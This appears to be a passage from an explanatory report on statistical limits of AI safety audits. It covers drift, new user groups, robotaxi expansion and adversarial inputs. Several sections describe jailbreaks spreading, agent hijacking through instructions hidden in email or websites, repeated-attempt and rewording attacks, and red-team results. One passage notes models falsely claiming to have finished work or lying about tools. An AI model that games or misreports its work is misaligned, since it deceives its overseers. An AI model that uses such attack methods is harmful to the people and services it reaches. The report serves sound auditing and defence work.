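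Researchers preregister a study by filing their predictions and tests before they see the results, which stops them from adjusting either to fit. Williams and colleagues filed their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model was released. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The tests, the kinds of failure and the two-week window stayed the same.

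Once they had seen the results, they found two mistakes. One was a programming error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts look worse than they were. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and which made the assumption of no change look worse. The *p*-values moved a good deal:

| Version | Replay against no change | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
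| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers caution against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The only forecasts that predate the release did not clearly beat either alternative. OpenAI's summary simply calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered, which is more generous than the paper's account. This history makes little difference to the question of persistence, because replay showed no clear advantage over the old rates in any of the three versions.

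### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside auditors rarely have a company's logs, so the researchers also replayed WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to have their chats published. If the age of the traffic mattered greatly, forecasts from WildChat should have been very inaccurate.

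Forecasts from WildChat were a little less accurate than forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations, with an average error factor of 2.44 compared with 1.75. The WildChat forecasts also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is a wide range, but the rates themselves spanned a factor of about 10,000.

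The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of failure related to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Sheahan and Carroll report raw error factors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. They also report an average factor of only 3.6 across eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, so a few enormous errors must weigh heavily in the first figure. The sample helps explain why these forecasts were worse. About two-thirds of its WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so few gave a model the chance to mishandle a long task.

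The forecasts based on WildChat had modest errors, but the researchers had replaced the old replies with new ones from current models. The results suggest that ordinary chat failures depend more on the model than on exactly who is asking. They don't support using the failure rate of GPT-4's replies in 2023 to forecast the failure rate of a model in 2026. An auditor who grades recorded replies has to assume that the system will stay much the same.

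### The record of election polls

Three model releases are too few to show how often a forecast from a sample goes badly wrong. Pollsters have made thousands of comparable forecasts that can be checked against official election results. For a poll of 800 people, they usually report a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. This margin comes from the formula for simple random sampling and covers only the error due to chance in who is selected.

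*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014.

| Office | Typical error expected from sampling | Actual typical error | Results inside the 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senator | 2.0 points | 3.7 points | 73% |
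| Governor | 2.1 points | 3.9 points | 74% |
| President | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 88% |

The typical error here is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. Sampling accounts for only about 30% of the average squared miss in the Senate polls. A newer analysis, *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, covers 10,443 polls up to 2025 and finds that about 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin of error, compared with the expected 5%.

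Polls of the same election shared much of the extra error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate that this shared error averaged 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors and 1.2 for presidential races. Averaging many polls doesn't remove it, just as grading more of November's replies doesn't remove the chance that November was an unusual month. The errors were also correlated across different races in the same state.

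### Separating changes of mind from other errors

Voters changing their minds after a poll explains little of the error in the final weeks. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues checked this with a second set of 7,040 polls from the last hundred days of campaigns. Polls from early in that period had larger errors, but those taken a month before the vote were about as accurate as those taken a week before. They attribute most of the remaining excess error to two causes: supporters of one candidate may be less willing to answer, and pollsters have to guess who will vote.

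Over longer periods, change matters much more. *Election polls are 95% confident but only 60% accurate* (Kotak and Moore, *Behavioral Science & Policy*, 2022) covers 1,931 polls, with 6,654 estimates of a candidate's share of the vote, from the American presidential elections of 2008 to 2020 and the early primaries in Iowa and New Hampshire. The polls' 95% intervals contained the real share about 60% of the time in the last week before the vote and about 40% of the time a year ahead. The 60% is lower than the figures from Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, but the two aren't directly comparable because Shirani-Mehr and colleagues removed undecided voters and minor candidates before measuring the error.

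To reach 95% coverage, the intervals would have had to be about twice as wide in the last week before the election and 3.5 times as wide 70 weeks before it. If the sources of error are independent, their squares add, so the total squared error is roughly 4 times the squared sampling error in the last week and roughly 12 times at 70 weeks. The increase from 4 to 12 times, about two-thirds of the total at 70 weeks, comes from the extra time.

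Some of these polling errors have no counterpart in an audit of logs. More than 90% of the people pollsters contact may not respond, but nonresponse doesn't arise when sampling logged replies. Predicting who will vote is closer to the auditor's problem, because no list of actual voters exists when the pollster draws the sample. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues class this as a fault in the list rather than as change over time, but an auditor likewise has no list of December's users before December.

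### Turning the record into a limit for December

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend that pollsters widen their margins of error using polls' average errors in past elections. An auditor can do something similar with the ChatGPT results. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, the old rate was within a factor of 5 of the new one for 19 of the 20 kinds of failure. Multiplying November's limit of 0.1% by 5 gives a limit of 0.5% for December.

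The confidence in that 0.5% is well below 95%. Even if the 20 kinds of failure were independent, one miss in 20 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22%. Adding the 5% risk that November's limit was too low brings the total risk to as much as 27%. The 20 cases are also not independent, since they all come from one company's change from one model to another. An auditor would learn far more from ten more releases than from ten more kinds of failure measured at the same release. OpenAI still makes such forecasts, including one in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) based on its employees' use of Codex.

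The factor of 5 is reasonable for planning if the service is a chat product, the failures are ordinary and occur at least a few times per 100,000 replies, and the changes are about as large as those ChatGPT went through between December 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do, such as new tools. The record does not cover failures too rare to appear in their samples. The polling factor of 2 does not apply to failure rates, because it describes errors in vote shares, which are mostly far above 0.1%, and includes the effect of people who refuse to answer.

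Publishing a record of errors may also reduce people's confidence less than one would hope. In a second experiment, Kotak and Moore showed 217 people a poll result in several formats, two of which stated how often past polls taken that long before an election had been right. Even when shown this record, participants on average trusted the poll more than the record justified.

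## New users and new uses absent from the log

Suppose the chat service launches in Uzbekistan on 1 December, and nobody wrote to it in Uzbek in November. If a topic doubles its share of the traffic, an auditor can correct for that by giving that topic's graded replies from November twice the weight, but this doesn't work for Uzbek because there are no graded Uzbek replies to weight.

Overlap is the condition that every kind of input in the future traffic also occurs in the log. If kind *k* makes up a share *p*(*k*) of November's inputs and *q*(*k*) of December's, overlap requires that

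*p*(*k*) > 0 whenever *q*(*k*) > 0

*Anchors Away* (2026), a paper on comparing medical treatments across separate trials, gives the same condition for patients' characteristics and notes that when overlap is limited, estimates rely on extrapolating beyond the data.

Without overlap, calculating the weight *q*(*k*)/*p*(*k*) for a kind of input missing from the log means dividing by zero. A program that adds up graded replies may never report the error, because the log has no replies of that kind. If the program leaves the other weights as they are, it counts every new input as a success. If it rescales them to add up to 100%, it assumes that new inputs fail at the average rate of the others. There is no evidence for either assumption.

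*Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) studies the same problem in experiments. In 2008 the Ugandan government invited young adults to apply for cash grants, screened the applications, and chose at random who got the money. The grants led to about 337 extra hours of vocational training per person. Reweighting the participants to match the rest of Northern Uganda on age, gender, education and possessions cuts the estimate to 207 hours. But the experiment included only people who had managed to fill in an application, which many people in the region would not have done. Even a perfect measure of motivation would not help, since the experiment had no unmotivated participants. Huang concludes that neither later adjustments nor more data on people's characteristics can overcome a lack of overlap between the participants and the wider population.

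### How much a new group can change the total

Suppose a share *w* of December's inputs is of kinds that the log lacks. Then

December rate = (1 − *w*) × old rate + *w* × new rate

where the old rate is the failure rate among the kinds that the log covers. If *w* is 2%, December's 10,000,000 inputs include 200,000 new ones. Suppose the old kinds still fail at most 0.1% of the time, which is already an assumption about drift. They then contribute at most 9,800 failures, and all 200,000 new inputs could fail as well. The limit is 209,800 failures, or about 2.1%.

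| New share of December's inputs | Limit if nothing is known about them | Limit if at most 1% of them fail | New rate that brings the limit to 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.101% | out of reach |
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.109% | 10.1% |
| 2% | 2.10% | 0.118% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10.09% | 0.190% | 1.1% |

The second column is practically the same as the total variation bound, and more grading again hardly helps. Even if all of November's traffic were graded and no failures were found, the 2.1% would fall only to 2.0%.

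The last column is based on an idea from Huang, who asks how different an omitted group would have to be to overturn a result. The error from ignoring the new group is *w* × (new rate − old rate), so it depends on the group's size and how much its rate differs from the old one. The total rate can also look acceptable when the new group's rate is too high. With *w* at 2%, a total failure rate of 0.2% could mean that one in twenty of the new users' replies fails.

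### Small groups and absent groups

A group that makes up 0.1% of November's log has 10,000 inputs, and a random sample of 3,000 will include about three of them. The certificate allows up to 9,979 failures in the log. All of these could belong to this group, so the certificate alone is compatible with a failure rate of 99.8% for these users. The group's three clean replies, taken separately, give a 95% upper limit of about 63% on their failure rate.

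The remedy is stratified sampling, in which the auditor sorts the frame into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. If 299 replies from the small group are clean, its limit is about 1%. With ten groups and 300 replies from each, the auditor has to review 3,000 replies. If all of them are clean, each group's limit is about 1%, or 1.8% if all ten limits have to hold together with 95% confidence. The auditor also has to know who belongs to which group, and a log may not record a user's age or country.

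Sampling a small group separately is useful if the group later grows. Suppose the group expands from 0.1% of the traffic to 2% in December and its failure rate stays the same. With only the three clean replies from the group, the upper limit on the failure rate for all December traffic is about 1.4%, and with 299 it is about 0.12%. Each of these figures combines two 95% limits, so the confidence is at least 90%. If the group had been absent in November, the limit would have been 2.1% however the auditor sorted the log.

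Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for very rare failures, with extra samples from the conversations where failures are most likely. They add that even this would not be enough if a model's new abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out.

### Is the input new, or only its share?

An input is of a new kind if something that affects failure takes a value in December that it never took in November.

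**A new language.** For ChatGPT, a language's growth is mostly a change in share. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who mainly use a language other than English are now over half of active users. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in share since July 2023. ChatGPT's log must contain many messages in each, but a smaller service's log might have none. A log can also lack combinations of language and topic. It may have thousands of messages in Uzbek and thousands about drug doses, but none about drug doses in Uzbek. With 50 languages and 20 topics, there are 1,000 combinations, so a sample of 3,000 replies averages three per combination.

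After a launch in a new country, people there may write in a familiar language about familiar topics, but a question about tenants' rights has a different correct answer. If everyone in the log lives in one country, the log has no data on how failures vary by country. The mix of topics may also change. In September 2025, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported that coding was over half of Claude usage in India and about a third worldwide. Reweighting the log can adjust for the extra coding, but not for laws that the log doesn't cover.

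**Younger users.** More messages from 20-year-olds would only change that group's share of ChatGPT traffic, since the Harvard Gazette reports that adults aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of the messages. Opening a service to 15-year-olds is a different kind of change, because a story that is fine for an adult may be a failure for a child who sends the same request. If minors already use the service and the company filtered them out of the sampling frame, the auditor can ask for the replies they received.

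A new tool can create a new kind of input even when the users stay the same. If the assistant gains an email-sending tool on 1 December, it will respond to a request to tell Anna that the user will be late by sending an email instead of drafting one. November's replies don't show whether it will choose the right Anna. An improved version of an old tool is a less clear case. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and multimedia's share of messages has since risen to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Earlier logs contain requests for pictures, but the replies came from the older tool.

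When another company builds the model into its own product, its software may send the model long instructions and customer records and act on the reply before anyone reads it. A chat log has few such inputs, if any, and one large customer could supply 2% of the traffic from its first day. The same task can also go differently in a different product. Anthropic's June 2026 *Economic Index* report found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human prompt. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude, when used through the programming interface, succeeded on about 60% of tasks under one hour and 45% of tasks over five hours. In the chat product, success declined much more slowly as tasks got longer, which Anthropic's researchers attribute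 to users correcting the model as they go. A chat log could therefore make an embedded product look more reliable than it is.

### How user populations have changed

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the service from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of usage. Early users were disproportionately male, but among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. By May 2025, adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

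The changes have continued in 2026. OpenAI reports that in France and Czechia the share of messages from people aged 35 or older rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, which counts visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together, also finds that older people account for much of the recent growth.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in Claude's chat product, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report *Learning curves*. Anthropic attributes this partly to school holidays and partly to an influx of casual users. The total variation distance between the two months, using only the categories of work, coursework and personal use, is 7%. In the worst case, a change of that size would raise a 0.1% limit to 7.1%.

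Still, almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, which is good evidence of overlap in broad tasks but weaker evidence about finer differences. Anthropic sorts conversations using O*NET, an American catalogue of occupational tasks, so an unfamiliar use may get the nearest existing label. Each of its samples also contains a million conversations, so a task that appears in one could easily be missing from an auditor's sample of 3,000.

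Existing users also find new uses. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economist's commentary on the study by Chatterji and colleagues, notes that later sign-ups send more non-work messages but that the differences between cohorts are fairly small. Much of the shift away from work therefore seems to have come from people who were already using ChatGPT. An auditor who counts new accounts to estimate *w* would miss these changes.

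### Robotaxis in new cities

Waymo's driverless taxis show what can happen when an AI system moves to new sites. Between 2021 and 2024, as CBT News describes, the company expanded from Phoenix into San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, compared the cars' crashes over about 50 million miles with those of local human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) gives the figures by city:

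| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The cars' crash rate was 24% of the human rate in Phoenix and close to that in Los Angeles, but it was 65% in San Francisco, about 2.7 times the Phoenix figure. The Phoenix data could not have shown which of the other two cities would differ.

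Human drivers also differ between cities, so not all of this variation comes from the cars. Austin's figure comes from a small sample, but Waymo had driven 10.7 million driverless miles there by the end of 2025, so a newer study could use much more data.

The study also included no freeway driving. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways or interstates in those years, according to Auto Service World. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company issued the recall in June 2026, after several cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Driving records without freeways would have been unlikely to reveal this problem.

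A crash rate also does not cover every failure that matters. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes robotaxis passing stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. Most of the incidents came after the company's software fix, and in November 2026 the federal road safety regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked.

### Will new users resemble old ones?

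The argument for applying the old rate to new users is that most people want similar things from a chatbot. Anthropic's finding about tasks and the ChatGPT forecasts both support this. In the forecasts, changes in people's conversations shifted failure rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. But both sets of conversations came from the same established service within a few months. Williams and colleagues list new applications, new third-party tools and world events among the things that could change later traffic.

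Newer users also appear to get worse results. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 after further controls for the model, type of use and country. People who had bad experiences may have left within six months, so the gap doesn't prove that users improve with experience. The cause matters less for a forecast, because an influx of new users would bring more unsuccessful conversations either way.

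If 2% of the traffic has a failure rate 5 percentage points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by 0.1 points. That hardly matters for a failure that affects one conversation in three, but it would raise a limit of 0.1% to 0.2%. The difference in failure rates could be much smaller for rare failures, which Anthropic's data don't cover.

An auditor can make the argument precise by stating how quickly the failure rate can change between similar groups. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) uses such an assumption to estimate effects for people unlike anyone in the data. In its tests, ordinary confidence intervals missed the true effect more often as overlap shrank, while intervals that allowed for the worst change the assumption permitted contained the true effect for the missing group every time. For the chat service, an auditor might assume that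 questions in Uzbek fail at most one percentage point more often than the log's questions, though that figure would need a justification. With Uzbek at 2% of the traffic, December's limit would then be about 0.12%.

Evidence about a missing group could come from groups already in the log. Huang recommends leaving out a known group and measuring the resulting error. Suppose the auditor knows the failure rates for 19 languages, but Uzbek is missing from the log. If Uzbek were exchangeable with the other 19, there would be at most a 5% chance that its failure rate was higher than all of theirs. But a company probably launches first in the languages its model handles best, so Uzbek is likely to be harder than a language picked at random from the 20.

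### Pilots, staged launches and targeted samples

A pilot replaces some of this guesswork with graded replies. Suppose 299 random replies from an Uzbek pilot are clean, and the auditor splits the 5% risk of error equally between the pilot and November's log. With Uzbek at 2% of traffic, the December limit is then about 0.145%. This assumes that later Uzbek users will resemble the people in the pilot. Volunteers may not be typical, for the same reason that grant applicants were not typical of Northern Uganda. People who give up during the pilot also skew its traffic towards those who got on well with the service.

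In a staged launch, the company opens the service to a small part of the new group and expands access if the results are good. Suppose 10,000 people in the new country have registered, and the company expects each to send 20 inputs a month. It first admits 500 accounts chosen at random. They send about 10,000 inputs, or 0.1% of the traffic, so even if every reply fails, the total failure rate stays at about 0.2%.

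The company chose the accounts at random from the whole list, so the sample also supports a conclusion about the 9,500 people still waiting. If the auditor grades everything the 500 users send and finds no failures, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.6% of the 10,000 accounts would have had a failure that month. The sample size for this calculation is the 500 users, rather than the 10,000 graded replies. The result covers only people who were on the list when the company made the draw, and an advertising campaign in January could bring in different kinds of users.

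A targeted sample is cheaper if the new group's traffic already exists somewhere, such as in an enterprise product that the original sampling frame left out. Otherwise, the company can pay Uzbek speakers to write prompts. Such prompts are good for finding problems before launch, but failure rates on written test sets can be hundreds of times higher than in real use.

Waymo expanded city by city, but expanding in stages is only useful if someone collects comparable data at each stage. IIHS says that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. Even good data from an early stage may miss people who want to misuse the service, since they can wait until it is open to everyone.

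## Inputs chosen by people trying to cause failures

Someone who wants a forbidden reply from the chat service can try different inputs until one works, then reuse it and share it. Because attackers choose inputs that cause failures, the traffic they add is likely to push the overall failure rate up. Drift, such as students sending more homework questions in December, could raise or lower the rate, because students aren't choosing questions to make the model fail.

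The failure rate in a log weights each input by how often it occurred, so an attack that nobody sent in November does not affect November's rate, even if it would have worked every time. The certificate allows up to 9,979 failures, all of which could be different successful attacks. Even if a complete count found no failures, someone might still find a working attack tomorrow.

### An attack that spreads

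Suppose somebody discovers an attack in early December and posts it online. Of December's 10,000,000 inputs, 50,000 (0.5%) use the attack, and 30,000 of those (60%) get a bad reply. The attack alone produces a failure rate of 0.3%, three times the November limit. If the other traffic fails 0.1% of the time, the total failure rate is about 0.4%.

The November certificate was still correct, because nobody used the attack that month. The total variation bound would have allowed for the change, with a limit of 0.6%, but only if the auditor had known in November that 0.5% of the traffic was about to change. The damage also depends on how soon the company notices the attack and blocks it.

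*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how users discover a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training), share it on social platforms and then adopt it at scale. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary queries from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. These figures are only a rough guide, since the data are old and the researchers reconstructed part of the timeline from votes on a website that collected jailbreaks. But *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still calls the evolution of attacks a central challenge.

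### Average rate, repeated attempts and worst case

The failure rate in a log is an average over traffic. A company worried about a determined attacker may care more about the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. For a failure that must never happen, it needs to know whether any input could cause it. These quantities can be very different. Suppose the model fails only on one odd phrase, which nobody typed in November. The failure rate for November is zero, but an attacker who finds the phrase can still make the model fail.

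If each of *n* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. The result grows quickly with the number of attempts:

| Attempts | If each succeeds 0.1% of the time | If each succeeds 0.001% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
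| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The 95% figure for 3,000 attempts comes from the same calculation as November's 0.1% limit. A failure rate low enough to satisfy an auditor therefore offers little protection against someone running a script that makes 3,000 attempts overnight. The attacker's *p* may also be much higher than the log's average, because attackers don't pick their inputs at random from ordinary traffic.

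### Why attempts are not independent

The formula can be badly wrong when someone repeats the same attack. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agent hijacking by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read. Over five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on every task. Success rates differed a great deal between tasks, and repetition helps much less on a task where the attack hardly ever works.

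Anthropic published a clearer case in July 2026, in its safety report on Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If the chance of success had been the same in every scenario, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them, but it did so in 13. In another test, the model operated a computer through its screen in 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of attempts succeeded. An equal chance in every scenario would have led to at least one success in about nine of them, but all the successes came from a single scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked.

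In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for this variation by giving each harmful request its own chance of success per attempt. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that resist all *N* attempts then falls roughly in proportion to *N* raised to the power −*α*, where a smaller *α* means more requests are very hard to break.

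For example, suppose *α* is 0.4 and half the requests have resisted 100 attempts. About 20% will then resist 1,000. If all requests were equally likely to resist each attempt, only about 0.1% would. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth, so a single-attempt test can rank attacks wrongly. The fitted curve applies only to the requests, attacker, model and grader in the test, and they warn that it may change if the requests do.

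Their model still treats repeated attempts at the same request as independent. Attackers learn from refusals, which can raise their chances on later attempts. But the company may ban them after the first few, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The formula's estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and an auditor can't tell which from the average failure rate alone.

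### Forecasting the riskiest queries

Two inputs that both received good replies may have had very different chances of receiving a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast failures that did not appear in a small test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's reply to it shows a particular behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost always look safe in a test that generates one reply, but a large deployment may include queries with much higher probabilities.

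The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of one in 100,000 forecasts the score of the riskiest query among 100,000. The straight-line relationship comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima such as record floods, and holds for the upper end of one broad family of distributions.

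Every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the failure probability by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the cutoff for the riskiest 1% is a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the cutoff for the riskiest 0.1% is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it shrinks to 2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and to 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000. The riskiest query in the test would fail about once in 10,000 tries, while the riskiest in 100,000 is predicted to fail about once in 60.

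Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk: the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply. This last measure, which they call aggregate risk, lets every query have its own probability:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The main tests used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest among 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of aggregate risk covered up to 500,000 queries. The queries were requests to Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses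 must have been enormous, although most of the probabilities were tiny. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all of the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with whole replies, forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

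The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The researchers ensured this by generating a pool of queries and dividing it into test and deployment sets. They studied only attackers who do not adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. In the December example, the attack worked 60% of the time but didn't exist in November, so extending a line fitted to November's ten riskiest queries could not have predicted it. The method corrects for the size of a deployment, which is a real weakness of small tests, but not for changes in who writes the queries or why.

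### Newer estimates of rare failures

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate elicitation probabilities for whole replies using 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling needs. They generate replies from a modified copy of the model that fails more often, then multiply each failure by the original model's probability of writing that reply, divided by the copy's. Pinterest makes the same correction when it samples risky posts more heavily. With this method, 500 replies can be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But it requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor of a commercial service couldn't use it without the company's help.

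The estimates were very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, with no attempt to get past the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, a small open model, the chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. An attacker needs no special skill to reword a request, and an auditor who measured only the original wording would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 200,000.

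They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so the two parts came from the same distribution, and almost every request would have had versions in both. The test shows that the forecast can work for new wordings of familiar requests, but not that it would work for a new kind of attack.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours without access to the model's weights. They generate prompts from an artificial distribution and calculate the probability in stages. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and one in ten of those reaches the third, the probability of reaching the third level is one in a thousand. They tested for excessively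 long and repetitive replies, and the results varied substantially with the model and the distribution of prompts. They therefore present the probabilities as a standard for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence."

Two other recent papers build on the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives precise estimates for individual rare events, which could serve as inputs to those forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method fixed and fine-tunes the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. Both are useful improvements when the source of queries is known, but an attacker who changes that source can still make the forecast wrong.

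### Attacks that are already in the log

A large service receives attacks every day, so one can reasonably argue that November's average failure rate already reflects them. Piet and colleagues found that the jailbreaks in their data changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up by retraining every week on its own labels. Retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary queries. If most attackers copy what worked last week, a recent log may predict next week's attacks fairly well.

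The same study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it, but some do. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. CAISI stresses that real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences. The attacks in the log were made against past defences. If the company blocks November's successful attacks on 1 December, the people who relied on them will look for others, and some attacks that failed in November may work on a new model. The frame may also leave out banned accounts and, with them, many past attacks.

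Publishing the certificate can change what attackers try. Suppose the auditor reports a failure rate of 1% in one language and 0.05% in the others. If attacks succeeded at those rates and attempts were independent, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time in the first language and 5% in the others, so attackers who read the report would know to use the first language. The company can withhold the breakdown, but a public claim of safety may still attract people who want to disprove it. It might also deter casual attackers, who may expect success to take too much work. It's unclear which effect is larger.

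Acting on the certificate can matter more than publishing it. Suppose the clean result leads the company to let the assistant read and send customers' email. An attack that could previously produce only an offensive reply might now leak private correspondence, so attackers have much more to gain. The company can't tell from November's log how hard people will try once the assistant has that access, because nobody who wrote the logged inputs had that incentive.

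### Evidence about the worst case

One reproducible attack proves that a failing input exists, however much clean traffic has been logged. If a model generates text partly at random, the claim must also specify how often an input has to cause a failure to count as a failing input. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. Almost every model has a failing input if any nonzero chance of failure counts, so it is more useful to ask whether an attacker can find an input that fails, say, half the time.

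Showing that no such input exists is much harder. Testers who adapt to the system find failures that fixed test sets miss. When CAISI adapted to one model, its success rate against that model rose from 11% to 81%. For this reason Williams and colleagues, whose forecasts concern average rates, still consider traditional stress tests crucial for rare and severe failures. But testers may find nothing because they looked in the wrong place. Jones and colleagues point out that testers can also find failures too rare to occur in practice.

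The value of a search that finds no failures depends on the attackers' skill, how many attempts they had and what they knew about the system. In Anthropic's coding tests, the attacker had practised on earlier models and broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might have broken more. In a separate test, professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios, and none succeeded against the model's strongest safeguards. Anthropic selected those scenarios, so the result doesn't support the limit that a random sample would have, which is 95% confidence that such attackers would succeed in at most 2.3% of all similar scenarios. Ten failed attempts by a professional are still better evidence about one scenario than ten ordinary inputs.

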